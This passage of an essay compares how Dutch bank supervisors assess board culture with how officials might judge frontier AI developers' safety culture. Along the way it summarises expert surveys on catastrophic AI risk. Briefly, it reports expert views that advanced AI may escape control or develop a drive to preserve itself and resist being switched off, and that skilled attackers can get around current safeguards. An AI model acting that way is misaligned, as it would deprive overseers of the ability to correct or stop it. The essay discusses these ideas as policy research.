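# Judging the safety culture of AI developers when there is no agreed standard of safe practice

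## How bank supervisors judge culture, and what an AI supervisor would lack

Safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that decide how people in an organisation treat safety, whatever the written rules say. Nuclear engineers brought the term into common use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and other hazardous industries took it up. Banks use a narrower term, risk culture, for the part of an organisation's culture that shapes how staff notice, discuss and take risks. Since the financial crisis of 2008, some bank supervisors have tried to judge risk culture. Their experience is the nearest model for how public officials could judge the safety culture of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

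A supervisor watches a firm continuously, can obtain its internal papers and question its staff, and has discretion to respond with a conversation, a demand for change or a formal order. An ordinary regulator, by contrast, writes rules and punishes those who break them. Bank supervisors use their discretion against a background of prudential norms, the rules and accepted practices that keep a bank solvent.

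The best known of these norms is the minimum capital ratio. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has €100 million of capital and €1 billion of assets, weighted by risk, so its ratio is 10 per cent. If a bad investment loses €30 million, the ratio drops to about 7 per cent, below the 8 per cent minimum in the international Basel standards. Nobody needs to argue about whether something has gone wrong. Other norms limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower or region (credit concentration), or require it to stay within its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk its board has said it will accept.

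A supervisor of AI developers would lack this background, because experts disagree about which research practices, safeguards and levels of risk are acceptable. But bank supervisors disagree about culture too, and some doubt that anyone can define a good one. Following a culture review from beginning to end helps show what banking has that AI lacks.

### A review of a board, step by step

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began supervising behaviour and culture in 2010. It hired organisational psychologists and change management specialists to do the work. According to an account of the method on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, DNB was the first supervisor in the world to treat behaviour and culture as risk factors. The account reports 52 examinations: 20 of banks, 16 of insurers, 10 of pension funds and 6 of trust offices. DNB still supervises behaviour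 and culture, according to its web page *Behaviour and culture in the financial sector*.

The legal basis for judging a bank's culture is broad. The Dutch Financial Supervision Act requires a bank to organise itself so that its operations are controlled and sound, and European guidelines add that those who oversee management must be ready and able to challenge it. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 book for fellow supervisors, takes these duties to cover conduct as well as structure. For example, a board may have the right committees but no member who dares to contradict the chief executive.

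DNB keeps its reviews of individual firms confidential and publishes only anonymised fragments. But the stages of a review are public, and the fragments show what happens at most of them. The most common type, a review of a management board, goes as follows.

**Choosing the firm and the question.** Sometimes an analysis of the whole sector points to a firm, for instance after upheaval at the top, and sometimes the firm's regular supervisors ask for help. One midsize firm with a record of compliance failures had been fined and had its risk management reorganised, both with little effect, and its regular supervisors told their colleagues that they could not understand its people's behaviour. The reviewers read up on the firm's market, business model, committees and personnel policies, then settle on a central question. Dutch financial firms have a management board that runs the company and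 a supervisory board that oversees the managers. At one large firm, DNB could not tell which board was in charge, and the reviewers chose to examine the supervisory board because it stood between the managers and the two main shareholders.

**Choosing a decision.** The reviewers then pick one strategic decision, such as a merger, a large investment or a new product, and follow how the board reached it. DNB has found that studying a concrete decision lets reviewers see habits that board members do not notice in themselves. They open the review with a meeting in person because they depend on people telling them things they would not say in reply to a letter.

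**Documents and self-assessments.** Supervisors draw their interview questions from minutes, scenario analyses and papers about the chosen decision. Each board member also fills in a self-assessment covering decision-making, leadership, communication and relations on the board. Some instead send a curriculum vitae or a letter saying they do not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists that they complete the self-assessment.

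Interviews are the core of the method. Interviewers speak to members of both boards and to staff, sometimes including risk managers, compliance officers and auditors. They prepare questions but can depart from them, and they take verbatim notes. They ask what each person's formal role in the decision was, what the person actually did, and why. They also listen for unusual word choices. On one board, everybody kept mentioning "respect". The interviewers asked each member what the word meant, and concluded that the members were still getting to know one another and being polite. DNB considered the politeness a risk because it held back plain criticism.

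Bank supervisors can survey staff at all levels about how their leaders make decisions and communicate. DNB's 2013 brochure *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* describes a survey with 30 statements. A typical statement is that leaders and managers behave according to the organisation's core values.

**Observation.** Two reviewers sit in on a board meeting. They watch who speaks, how often, whom the chair passes over and how people sit, and pay little attention to the subject under discussion. At one meeting the chief executive and the finance director whispered while the chairman was talking, the chief executive sat an arm's length from the table with folded arms, and another member looked out of the window. Afterwards all the members admitted to an atmosphere of distrust. The brochure also mentions observing lunch in the staff canteen and conversations at the drinks machine.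 DNB accepts that a single meeting is not enough to support a major conclusion, and tends to observe late in a review, to confirm or challenge what other evidence suggests.

**Group dynamics.** The reviewers use all this to describe how the board works as a group: its size and mix of expertise, how members treat one another, how they handle conflict, and whether risk and compliance staff have any influence compared with staff who bring in revenue. They look for patterns identified in research on groups. One is a strain for consensus, in which people drop a minority view because holding it is uncomfortable. Another is an information-sharing bias, in which members discuss what everybody already knows and don't share what only they know. On one supervisory board with many nationalities, a small circle that included the chairman received information early and had an outsized influence on decisions.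 The chairman said he had not realised how difficult it would be to listen to new members instead of explaining how things were done.

At the Dutch central bank (DNB), each reviewer sorts the evidence alone before the team does so together. The team accepts a conclusion only if several of its tools support it. Supervisors who took no part in the review, some of them from the separate Dutch authority for financial markets, then challenge the findings, and they do so again after the team has settled on a rating. A red rating means that the board cannot see the risk in its own conduct, and DNB moves to formal measures on a short deadline. An orange rating covers serious risks that have usually not yet caused major financial trouble. DNB calls orange the most complex category, since there is little visible damage. A green rating leads to little more than encouragement.

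After an assessment, DNB prefers a confrontational conversation with the board to a long report. It says which patterns it considers risky and what it expects to change, but leaves the remedy to the firm because, in its view, the culture belongs to the firm. It then checks whether the change happens and lasts. More than half of the boards it had assessed by 2015 showed serious problems, and in some cases board members lost their posts.

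Much of DNB's evidence consists of perceptions, and DNB responds to the charge of subjectivity with its rule about using several tools and with hostile review by colleagues. These safeguards help establish whether a pattern exists. If the minutes, the interviews and the meeting all show that nobody contradicts the chief executive, the pattern is probably real. But agreement among tools cannot show that the pattern is dangerous, since plenty of successful companies have had domineering chief executives. An outside consultancy interviewed board members of nine firms, along with experts and officials, and reported general approval of the method, but approval doesn't show that such patterns are dangerous either. To call the pattern a risk, DNB has to connect it to something else.

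### From a behaviour to a risk that already has a name

The connection is clearest in an anonymised case in DNB's book. A small financial firm, part of a larger group, had been losing money. Its investment strategy banned a class of equities because of heavy earlier losses. The board still approved a proposal that included those equities, probably to raise income. It had not brought in its risk and compliance officers early, so the risk analysis left out several major risks. The chief executive pushed the proposal through and obstructed further questions. The firm lost a substantial part of its capital.

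DNB's finding links behaviour to a decision, and the decision to a risk. The chief executive was dominant and specialists were involved too late to matter, so the board approved an investment without seriously examining what could go wrong. The decision created a risk that bankers already had names for, because the purchase went against the firm's own strategy and the loss came out of its capital. A chief executive accused of being overbearing can reply that the critics are oversensitive, but it is much harder to answer a finding that the purchase went against the firm's strategy and lost it money.

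The same chain appears in the best-known example in the book, the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO by the Royal Bank of Scotland and two partners. In a 2011 report quoted by DNB, the UK's financial regulator found that the board had followed formal process, but it found no evidence of penetrating analysis of what the deal meant for capital and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand). A former director later spoke of an element of groupthink. Here too, the social observation matters because it is tied to capital and liquidity.

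*Supervisors on Supervision*, published by the research firm Starling Insights, collects remarks by supervisors and others. In its chapter on past efforts, a former Singaporean official recalls that one of the country's smallest banks had far too much credit exposure to Indonesia when the Asian financial crisis came. It did not collapse, but another bank took it over. The official says this made Singapore's banks wary of fads and of concentration, so when complicated packages of debt became fashionable before 2008, supervisors would ask a bank whether it understood them and why it wanted them.

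A participant in the same collection gives a two-part test of whether a bank keeps to its own risk appetite. The supervisor asks whether anyone has made a loan outside the limits the bank set itself and, if the loan was profitable, whether the bank rewarded or penalised the salesperson. The second answer is evidence about culture, but the supervisor can only ask for it because the bank has set limits.

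DNB also makes findings when there has been no breach. At the trading department of a large firm, reviewers found that staff based decisions mainly on profit and on whether they stayed within numerical risk limits. DNB saw a risk in this, because traders who look only at the numbers may stop exercising judgement about individual deals, and because the group never reviewed its decisions to learn from them. This forecast is plausible, but much easier to dispute than the finding about the banned equities. Even here, though, both sides knew that a bad outcome would be trading losses that reduce capital.

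### Does banking have a settled standard of good culture?

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, supervises the culture of banks without prescribing one. It wrote in 2013 that it "neither assumes nor expects a precisely defined corporate culture". Firms often ask it to describe the culture it wants, and it declines, arguing that no single way of running an organisation suits every firm and that a supervisor who dictated one would be taking over the board's job. It does enforce a minimum standard. It treats some behaviour, such as groupthink, as a risk on any board in any circumstances, but firms that meet the minimum may differ.

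International guidance is no more prescriptive. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published guidance on risk culture in 2014 that gives supervisors four indicators: the tone that leaders set, whether staff answer for the risks they take, whether people communicate openly and challenge one another, and whether pay and promotion encourage sound risk-taking. The guidance doesn't specify how much challenge on a board is enough or how a bonus scheme should work. DNB cites the consultancy Paradigm Risk's criticism of the FSB's draft and shares the firm's worry that a blueprint makes culture look like a matter of pressing the right buttons.

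Many of the speakers in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* go further. The collection is a draft issued for public comment, and Starling sells tools for measuring behaviour in firms, so it has an interest in the conclusion that current methods are weak. Still, the speakers are candid and have experience of the work. One says that supervisors still struggle to tell good culture from bad except in hindsight, and that almost all their examples, such as Lehman, Enron and Wells Fargo, are retrospective. A former official of Singapore's monetary authority, which also had no prescriptive definition of good culture, remembers that firms saw the assessments as subjective and resisted them, which could weaken the recommendations. Others have stopped using the word "culture" and talk about incentives, or about how a firm reacts when one of its most successful people misbehaves.

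The law does not supply the missing definition. One participant in Starling Insights asks whether enforcement action over "poor culture" would survive a legal challenge, since a breach of a capital rule is clear but a case about culture has to rest on circumstantial evidence and patterns. Under Australia's criminal code, prosecutors have been able since 2001 to prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A lawyer who had opposed the provision says that nobody had brought a case under it by 2025.

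Some would remove the supervisor's opinion from the assessment. The American Bankers Association, the trade body for US banks, defines culture as consistency in carrying out the firm's stated aims. By that definition, a bank that consistently pursues reckless aims has nothing wrong with its culture. Some officials sympathise with this view. One supervisor quoted by Starling Insights says that if a board took maximising shareholder value as its only principle, the supervisor should accept that in its guidance and ask how the board measures its adherence. But the same person adds that supervisors must protect creditors and the stability of the financial system whatever values a board picks. DNB takes a middle position. It asks whether decisions are consistent with the firm's long-term aims and whether they are balanced, meaning that the board has identified and weighed the risks and the interests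 of everyone with a stake in the firm.

In the United States the doubts have turned into policy. A participant in the Starling collection worries about a strong drive there to concentrate on financial risk and play down "the soft-stuff", because they believe poor risk culture was a root cause of the 2008 crisis. In October 2025 two federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to tie their formal criticisms of banks much more closely to material financial harm. Under the proposal, a practice would be unsafe or unsound only if it departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either had materially harmed the bank's finances or was likely to do so or to cost the deposit insurance fund. That autumn the Federal Reserve also told its examiners to put material financial risks first.

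A culture finding could still stand under such a regime, but only if the supervisor firmly established the last link in DNB's chain. The finding about the banned equities would pass, but the one about politeness on the board that kept saying "respect" probably would not. The American wording also assumes that generally accepted standards of prudent operation exist, which is true for banks, at least in outline.

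### What banking does have

So bank supervisors have no agreed picture of good culture, but they do agree on how a bank's failure causes harm: depositors and other creditors lose money or fear that they will, the fear spreads to other banks, and the public pays. Even people who disagree about whether culture belongs in supervision at all accept that account. Supervisors also agree on the main ways to measure how close a bank is to that harm, which are its capital, its liquidity, the concentration of its lending, and its position against limits it set for itself.

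These measures are far from perfect. DNB began examining culture because capital and liquidity requirements had not prevented the excessive risk-taking before 2008. But an agreed measure can be wrong and still be useful in a dispute, because both sides know what would count as a bad result. A supervisor and a chief executive will agree on whether a loss used up a third of the bank's capital, even if they never agree on whether the chief executive is domineering.

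The measures also give bank supervisors a fallback. One supervisor quoted by Starling Insights doubts that supervisors can do much about culture, and suggests instead that they recognise it for what it is and require the bank to hold a larger financial cushion against it. This works because the harm and the remedy are both financial. It is hard to think of a cushion that an AI developer could hold against the risk that its model helps somebody build a weapon.

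Bank supervisors can also compare many banks. One supervisor in the same collection, responsible for hundreds of banks, asks why only about four had run into serious trouble in the previous 18 months, and what was different about those four. Comparing the four with the rest is a rough experiment. An AI supervisor would have much less to compare, because there are only a handful of leading AI developers and the record of accidents is short.

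Nearly everyone in AI accepts that an AI system that helped to cause mass deaths would be a catastrophe. They disagree about whether a particular model makes such an event more likely, by what route, and which test results would show it. Bankers settled the corresponding questions about insolvency long ago, though imperfectly.

### Supervising a field whose rules are not yet known

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them: tighten security, restrict some uses, or hold the model back. Each developer writes its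 own framework and picks its own thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out measures in writing, but neither gives an agreed figure for how much risk is too much. A developer's framework is the nearest thing in AI to a bank's risk appetite, but a bank sets its appetite within limits that others impose.

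The legal scholar Peter Wills argues that the lack of an agreed standard is a reason to supervise AI developers. To write a good rule, an official has to know which conduct to require, and in frontier AI nobody knows that. The technology also changes faster than legislation, and most of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. A fixed rule written too early would either miss the danger or forbid harmless things. An official who can look inside a developer and adjust demands as understanding improves does not need to know the right rule at the start, and may be well placed to help write it later.

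The argument is strong on access and learning, but weaker when the supervisor has to tell a company that it has behaved badly. Bank supervisors use their discretion to decide how to apply existing norms and how early to step in before a bank breaches one. If the rules are unknown, an AI supervisor has no known norm to tie a finding about culture to. The uncertainty that makes supervision attractive for AI therefore also makes the supervisor's judgement easier to dismiss than a bank supervisor's.

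### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a frontier AI developer is about to release a new model. Its safety team asks for a six-week delay to finish its tests. Management refuses, records its reasons, and releases the model on the planned date. Outside experts who examine the matter split evenly on whether the release was acceptable, and no harm follows.

Because professional opinion is evenly split, a supervisor cannot simply adopt the consensus. Nothing bad happened, so the supervisor cannot rely on hindsight, which is how supervisors in the Starling collection say they usually recognise a bad culture. Management heard the request and wrote down why it refused, so nobody can accuse it of ignoring its own specialists or hiding what it did. The case does not specify what the developer's safety framework promised, what reasons management recorded, or how the argument inside the company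 went.

A team using DNB's method could take the release as its strategic decision, read the papers, interview the safety team and the managers, survey the staff and sit in on a meeting. It might find that the safety team joined the discussion early and spoke freely, or that everybody knew the date was fixed and the request was a formality. Some of the evidence would favour the company, since DNB's brochure includes, among its examples of good practice, minutes that show which considerations a board weighed. The team could then describe the behaviour and its effect on the decision, but it would also have to name the risk. In the case of the small firm and its banned equities, DNB could point to the firm's own strategy and to the missing capital. Here the team could point to six weeks of unfinished tests, but half of the experts would say that the tests did not need finishing.

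## What experts disagree about, and how deeply

In the invented case, outside experts split evenly over the release, and the supervisor has to find out what they disagree about. One expert who calls the release acceptable may think the unfinished tests were very unlikely to find anything. Another may expect the tests to find a dangerous capability but trust the filters to keep users away from it. A third may accept that the release carried a real danger but think the model's benefits outweighed it. The supervisor would need different evidence to challenge each of them.

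### Facts, safeguards and values

The expert who expects the tests to find nothing is making a forecast that can be checked directly. The safety team can finish its six weeks of work after the release, and everyone can then see whether the model has the capability. That would show who was right about the model, but not whether management was right to take the risk.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to check. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating the probability, so each figure reflects one person's view of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope. Evidence can still narrow the range of estimates, for example by showing whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. But conclusive evidence for the worst forecasts might come only if the disaster happens.

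People who trust the filters believe they work, and a developer can test this by paying skilled people to attack a filter and recording how often they get through. The result shows how well the filter withstood those attackers, on that model, in the time they had. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published that November, concluded that sophisticated attackers can get around current safeguards, that the safeguards' effectiveness varies from one use to another, and that developers often apply them inconsistently. It also described "significant disagreement" about whether current approaches are sufficient. Better tests could reduce that disagreement, but attackers also improve, so a safeguard that works this year may need testing again next year.

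Experts who agree on the facts can still disagree about values. Suppose two experts agree that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and a 99 per cent chance of doing no harm and saving lives through better medicine. The expected loss is 1 per cent of a million, or 10,000 lives. An expert who only compares expected deaths with expected lives saved will accept the release if the model would save more than about 10,100 people when all goes well, because 99 per cent of 10,100 is roughly 10,000. The other expert refuses at that figure, and would still refuse at 100,000, because the people who would die never agreed to the gamble. No experiment can settle this dispute, because neither expert is mistaken about the model.

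### How far apart the forecasts are

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects prominent researchers' guesses of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun puts it at zero, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100 per cent. People known for their views may hold stronger ones than their colleagues, so a larger group is a better guide.

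The most detailed recent evidence comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally grave damage to things like democracy or privacy.

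For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest averages were 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21 per cent for the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes, and their published figures allow a rough estimate of the spread. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. About 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them rated the risk, the standard deviation of their answers was about 26 points (2.4 times the square root of 120). Since nobody can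 answer below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means that many experts gave low figures and some gave very high ones. That is a wide spread for people who had seen one another's reasons and could have changed their minds.

Experts did reach consensus on other questions. Saeri and colleagues asked them to rate who is exposed to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, and counted a consensus when at least 90 per cent of ratings fell within one point of the median, the middle answer, and most fell on the median itself. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent of results met this test, compared with 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The experts mostly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities carry the main responsibility, and that users and the public are most exposed.

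The study also separates disagreements that better data could resolve from those it could not. Who is exposed to a risk is largely a factual matter. Saeri and colleagues argue that whether companies supplying computing power should be held responsible for accidents involving many AI systems depends on how one thinks liability should work.

The study counts a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths as a catastrophe, so an expert who gives a probability of 20 per cent may have a financial crisis in mind. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. Part of the difference between forecasts comes from these definitions, and a supervisor could remove that part by asking everyone about the same event. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than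 others do, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company.

For a supervisor, a bigger gap is that the study did not ask which safeguards work. The experts gave a second set of probabilities, assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and the average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent. The researchers kept the description of those efforts short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have pictured stricter testing and another a new law. The drop shows that experts think something would help, but nobody could use it to decide whether a particular developer's filter was good enough.

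### Why they disagree

One explanation for the disagreement is that many experts do not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by asking 111 people, mostly academic researchers in machine learning, how well they knew various technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its owners can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that fears of catastrophe are overstated, and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. People in the other saw AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

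Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than academics with the statement about switching AI off, with average ratings of 1.29 and 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Respondents agreed more on general questions, with 77 per cent saying that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent also thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is possible because thinking that a risk deserves concern doesn't commit anyone to a view of how likely it is.

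Field found that 63 per cent of the experts studied had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. If so, a supervisor could narrow the disagreement by having every expert read the same material.

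Field's data do not establish that familiarity makes people more worried about AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The worry could come first, since people who fear AI have a reason to read about it. About one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Field also asked participants to read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and found no clear change in their opinions. This is weak evidence that opinions are fixed, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes.

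Field's survey also shows that factual beliefs may be hard to separate from preferences. Participants who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon rated the statement about switching AI off 3.4 on average, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI rated it 1.8. (Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.) People who believe an off switch works have good reason to want faster progress, but wanting faster progress can also make it easier to believe in the off switch. The correlation cannot show which happened, so a supervisor should not assume that an expert's technical opinion is unaffected by the expert's hopes.

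Experts' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The company researchers mostly expected steady improvements to current methods to lead to automation, while the academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

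Each camp explained why it thought the other was wrong. Company researchers said that they had watched one supposed barrier after another fall, and that outsiders had not seen this firsthand. Academics pointed to decades of unfulfilled promises in AI, and some company researchers agreed that universities discourage talk of runaway progress. Sceptics also said that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations may be right. The sample was small and not random, and one author alone developed the categories for the answers. Still, the interviews suggest that a supervisor who consults only company researchers, or only academics, may partly determine the answer by that choice. In the invented case, an even split might reflect where the experts work.

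### Releasing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish them, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain the model.

Opponents of releasing the weights of the most capable models argue that the developer permanently gives up control. Users can remove the safeguards by further training, and the developer can no longer see what they do with the model or take it back if someone discovers a dangerous use. On this view, the developer is best placed to prevent harm. One expert in the Delphi study made a similar argument about misinformation, saying that people are responsible for what they share but the platform is the best place to intervene.

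Supporters of open weights argue that closed models leave a powerful technology in the hands of a few companies. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model without asking permission and let smaller firms build on it without depending on a rival. Supporters also point out that a general technology with no harmful uses would have few useful ones. Another participant in the Delphi study, writing about discrimination, compared AI to knives, saying that a manufacturer held responsible for every stabbing would end up selling blunt ones.

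Supporters and opponents of publishing model weights can both claim to be preventing a catastrophe. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, and the concentration of power 18 per cent. Publishing weights may raise the risk of misuse and lower the risk of concentration. Evidence can help show how much an open model adds to what a criminal could already do, and whether any safeguard survives retraining, but it cannot settle how to weigh one risk against the other.

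In 2023, experts were already less united on open-sourcing than on most safety practices. Nearly 14 per cent of those surveyed for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) disagreed with a practice labelled "no unsafe open-sourcing", one of the highest rates of disagreement in the survey. The label is loose enough that a developer could support the practice and still publish its model's weights, on the ground that the release is safe.

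### Stopping training

Most experts in the 2023 survey agreed in principle that a developer should stop if a model in training develops dangerous abilities before the developer has suitable safeguards. Pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities scored 1.6 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents from AI companies gave it 1.4 and the others 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant.

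Supporters of stopping argue that a model can do harm before its release, because thieves may steal it or the company may use it internally to speed up its own research, where outsiders cannot see the results. They also argue that a fixed limit makes it harder for a company to talk itself into continuing. In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed people about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. A former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

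Opponents of red lines accept that some models may be dangerous but doubt that anyone can choose the right limit in advance. They argue that a precise limit, such as a test score, stops matching the danger it was meant to capture, and that nobody can tell when a developer has crossed a vague one. One company researcher expected today's limits to look "pretty silly" later, because a model might cross them without anything bad happening, and a ban would have held back real progress. The researchers disagreed about red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency, including reports on how far companies have automated their own research.

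The other objection is that a developer that stops alone bears all the losses while everyone shares the safety benefit, and a less careful competitor may take the lead. Anthropic once pledged to pause in such circumstances but dropped the pledge in 2026. The same problem is also an argument for a common rule, and some researchers want an international agreement to limit AI development.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such an agreement could end. One option is for a council of safety experts to decide when AI is safe enough to relax the limits. Finke expects governments to resist this, even if they respect the council. A government might care more about mass unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, or be more or less cautious than the council, and would then see the council's verdict as a limit on its sovereignty. Alternatively, the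 council could judge narrower technical problems chosen in advance, much as mathematicians judge proofs. Finke notes that companies would then work hard to satisfy the condition, whether or not they had reduced the danger it was supposed to measure.

A supervisor judging a developer that kept training would therefore find broad support for pausing but no agreement on when to pause. Some of the missing evidence is about safeguards and some is about rivals, because the case for one company stopping alone is much weaker if another would soon reach the same point.

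### Accepting a chance of catastrophe

Some people think no benefit could justify certain AI systems. Finke cites a proposal that humanity should never develop AI beyond a certain level, which would make an agreement to limit it permanent. Defenders of this position can argue that extinction cannot be reversed or compensated for, and that no company has the right to impose even a small chance of it on everyone else.

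Others would set a limit above zero, as society does for other hazards. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks they cite are American guidelines on dam safety. Engineers can estimate how often a dam will fail from long experience of other dams, whereas the 10 per cent figure for AI is an average of beliefs. Saeri and colleagues describe it as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. Even so, few people would need a precise estimate to reject one chance in ten of a million deaths. The dispute is harder to settle at one in a thousand or one in a million, where a tenfold difference in the estimate could change the decision and nobody can estimate that precisely.

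A third position holds that how much risk is acceptable depends on what AI could bring in return. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much a planner acting for society would pay to remove the risk entirely. The answer depends on the benefits if AI goes well, such as faster economic growth or better medicine, and on how much the planner values people who are not yet born. On this view, refusing every risk also does harm, because people will die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Critics reply that the planner's calculation ignores who benefits and who is harmed. In the Delphi study, the public was among the groups most exposed to harm, while the companies making the decisions would collect much of the profit.

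A supervisor could ask every expert to state the probability, harm and benefit separately. This might remove some disagreement, because two people who say "too dangerous" may be thinking of different events. The disagreement between someone who adds up expected benefits and someone who insists on consent would remain, and knowing more about AI models gives nobody special authority to settle it.

### Where experts agree

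A 2023 survey found broad support among experts for many safety practices. Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts and got answers from 51, about half of whom worked at AI companies. The respondents rated 50 practices, and on average 85 per cent agreed with each one. The practices with 98 per cent agreement included testing for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before release, audits by outsiders, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Reporting safety incidents and having a plan for security breaches each scored 1.7 out of 2, and protection against espionage scored 1.6. Telling rival companies before releasing a powerful model had the least support, at 0.4.

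Schuett and colleagues suspected they got so much agreement partly because they described the practices in general terms. Their sample was also mainly people who already worked on AI safety and governance. Field's later survey reached more ordinary machine learning researchers, who were much more likely to think the dangers exaggerated. The 2023 result, now more than three years old, is therefore best read as agreement among people who already took the risks seriously. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on how well different safeguards work.

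According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled by late 2025, although it remained uncertain how well their measures protect against harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out current practice, relevant standards and unsolved problems for each part of risk management. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an agreement about which questions to study, and people can agree on those while disagreeing about the answers.

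This agreement would help the supervisor if the developer in the invented case had not tested for dangerous capabilities, which almost nobody would defend. But the developer did test, and the dispute is about whether it could release the model before the tests were finished. The experts in 2023 agreed that companies should test but did not say how much testing is enough. Schuett and colleagues also listed as an open question what a company should do after it finds a dangerous capability.

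| Matter | Where experts stand | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Agreed | How much testing is enough, and what a bad result requires |
| Protecting models from theft | Agreed | How strong the protection must be |
| Reporting safety incidents | Agreed | Which events count, and who should be told |
| Telling outsiders about automated AI research | Partly agreed | How much to disclose, and to whom |
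| Pausing when tests find dangerous capabilities | Partly agreed | Where to set the limit, and whether to stop if rivals continue |
| How well current safeguards work | Contested | Whether they hold against skilled attackers |
| Publishing the weights of the most capable models | Contested | How much misuse it adds, and how to weigh that against concentrated power |
| How likely a catastrophe is | Contested | Nearly everything, including the definition |
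| What chance of catastrophe is acceptable | Contested | Whether benefits can justify any chance, and who may decide |

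## Holding a developer to its own published commitments

When the small Dutch firm bought equities that its own strategy banned, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) could hold the firm to that strategy without proving that the equities were a bad investment. A supervisor of frontier AI developers could likewise check whether a developer's conduct matches the safety framework it wrote for itself. This standard requires less agreement among experts than any other, because two experts who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree that the company promised to finish certain tests before release and didn't.

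### What the supervisor compares

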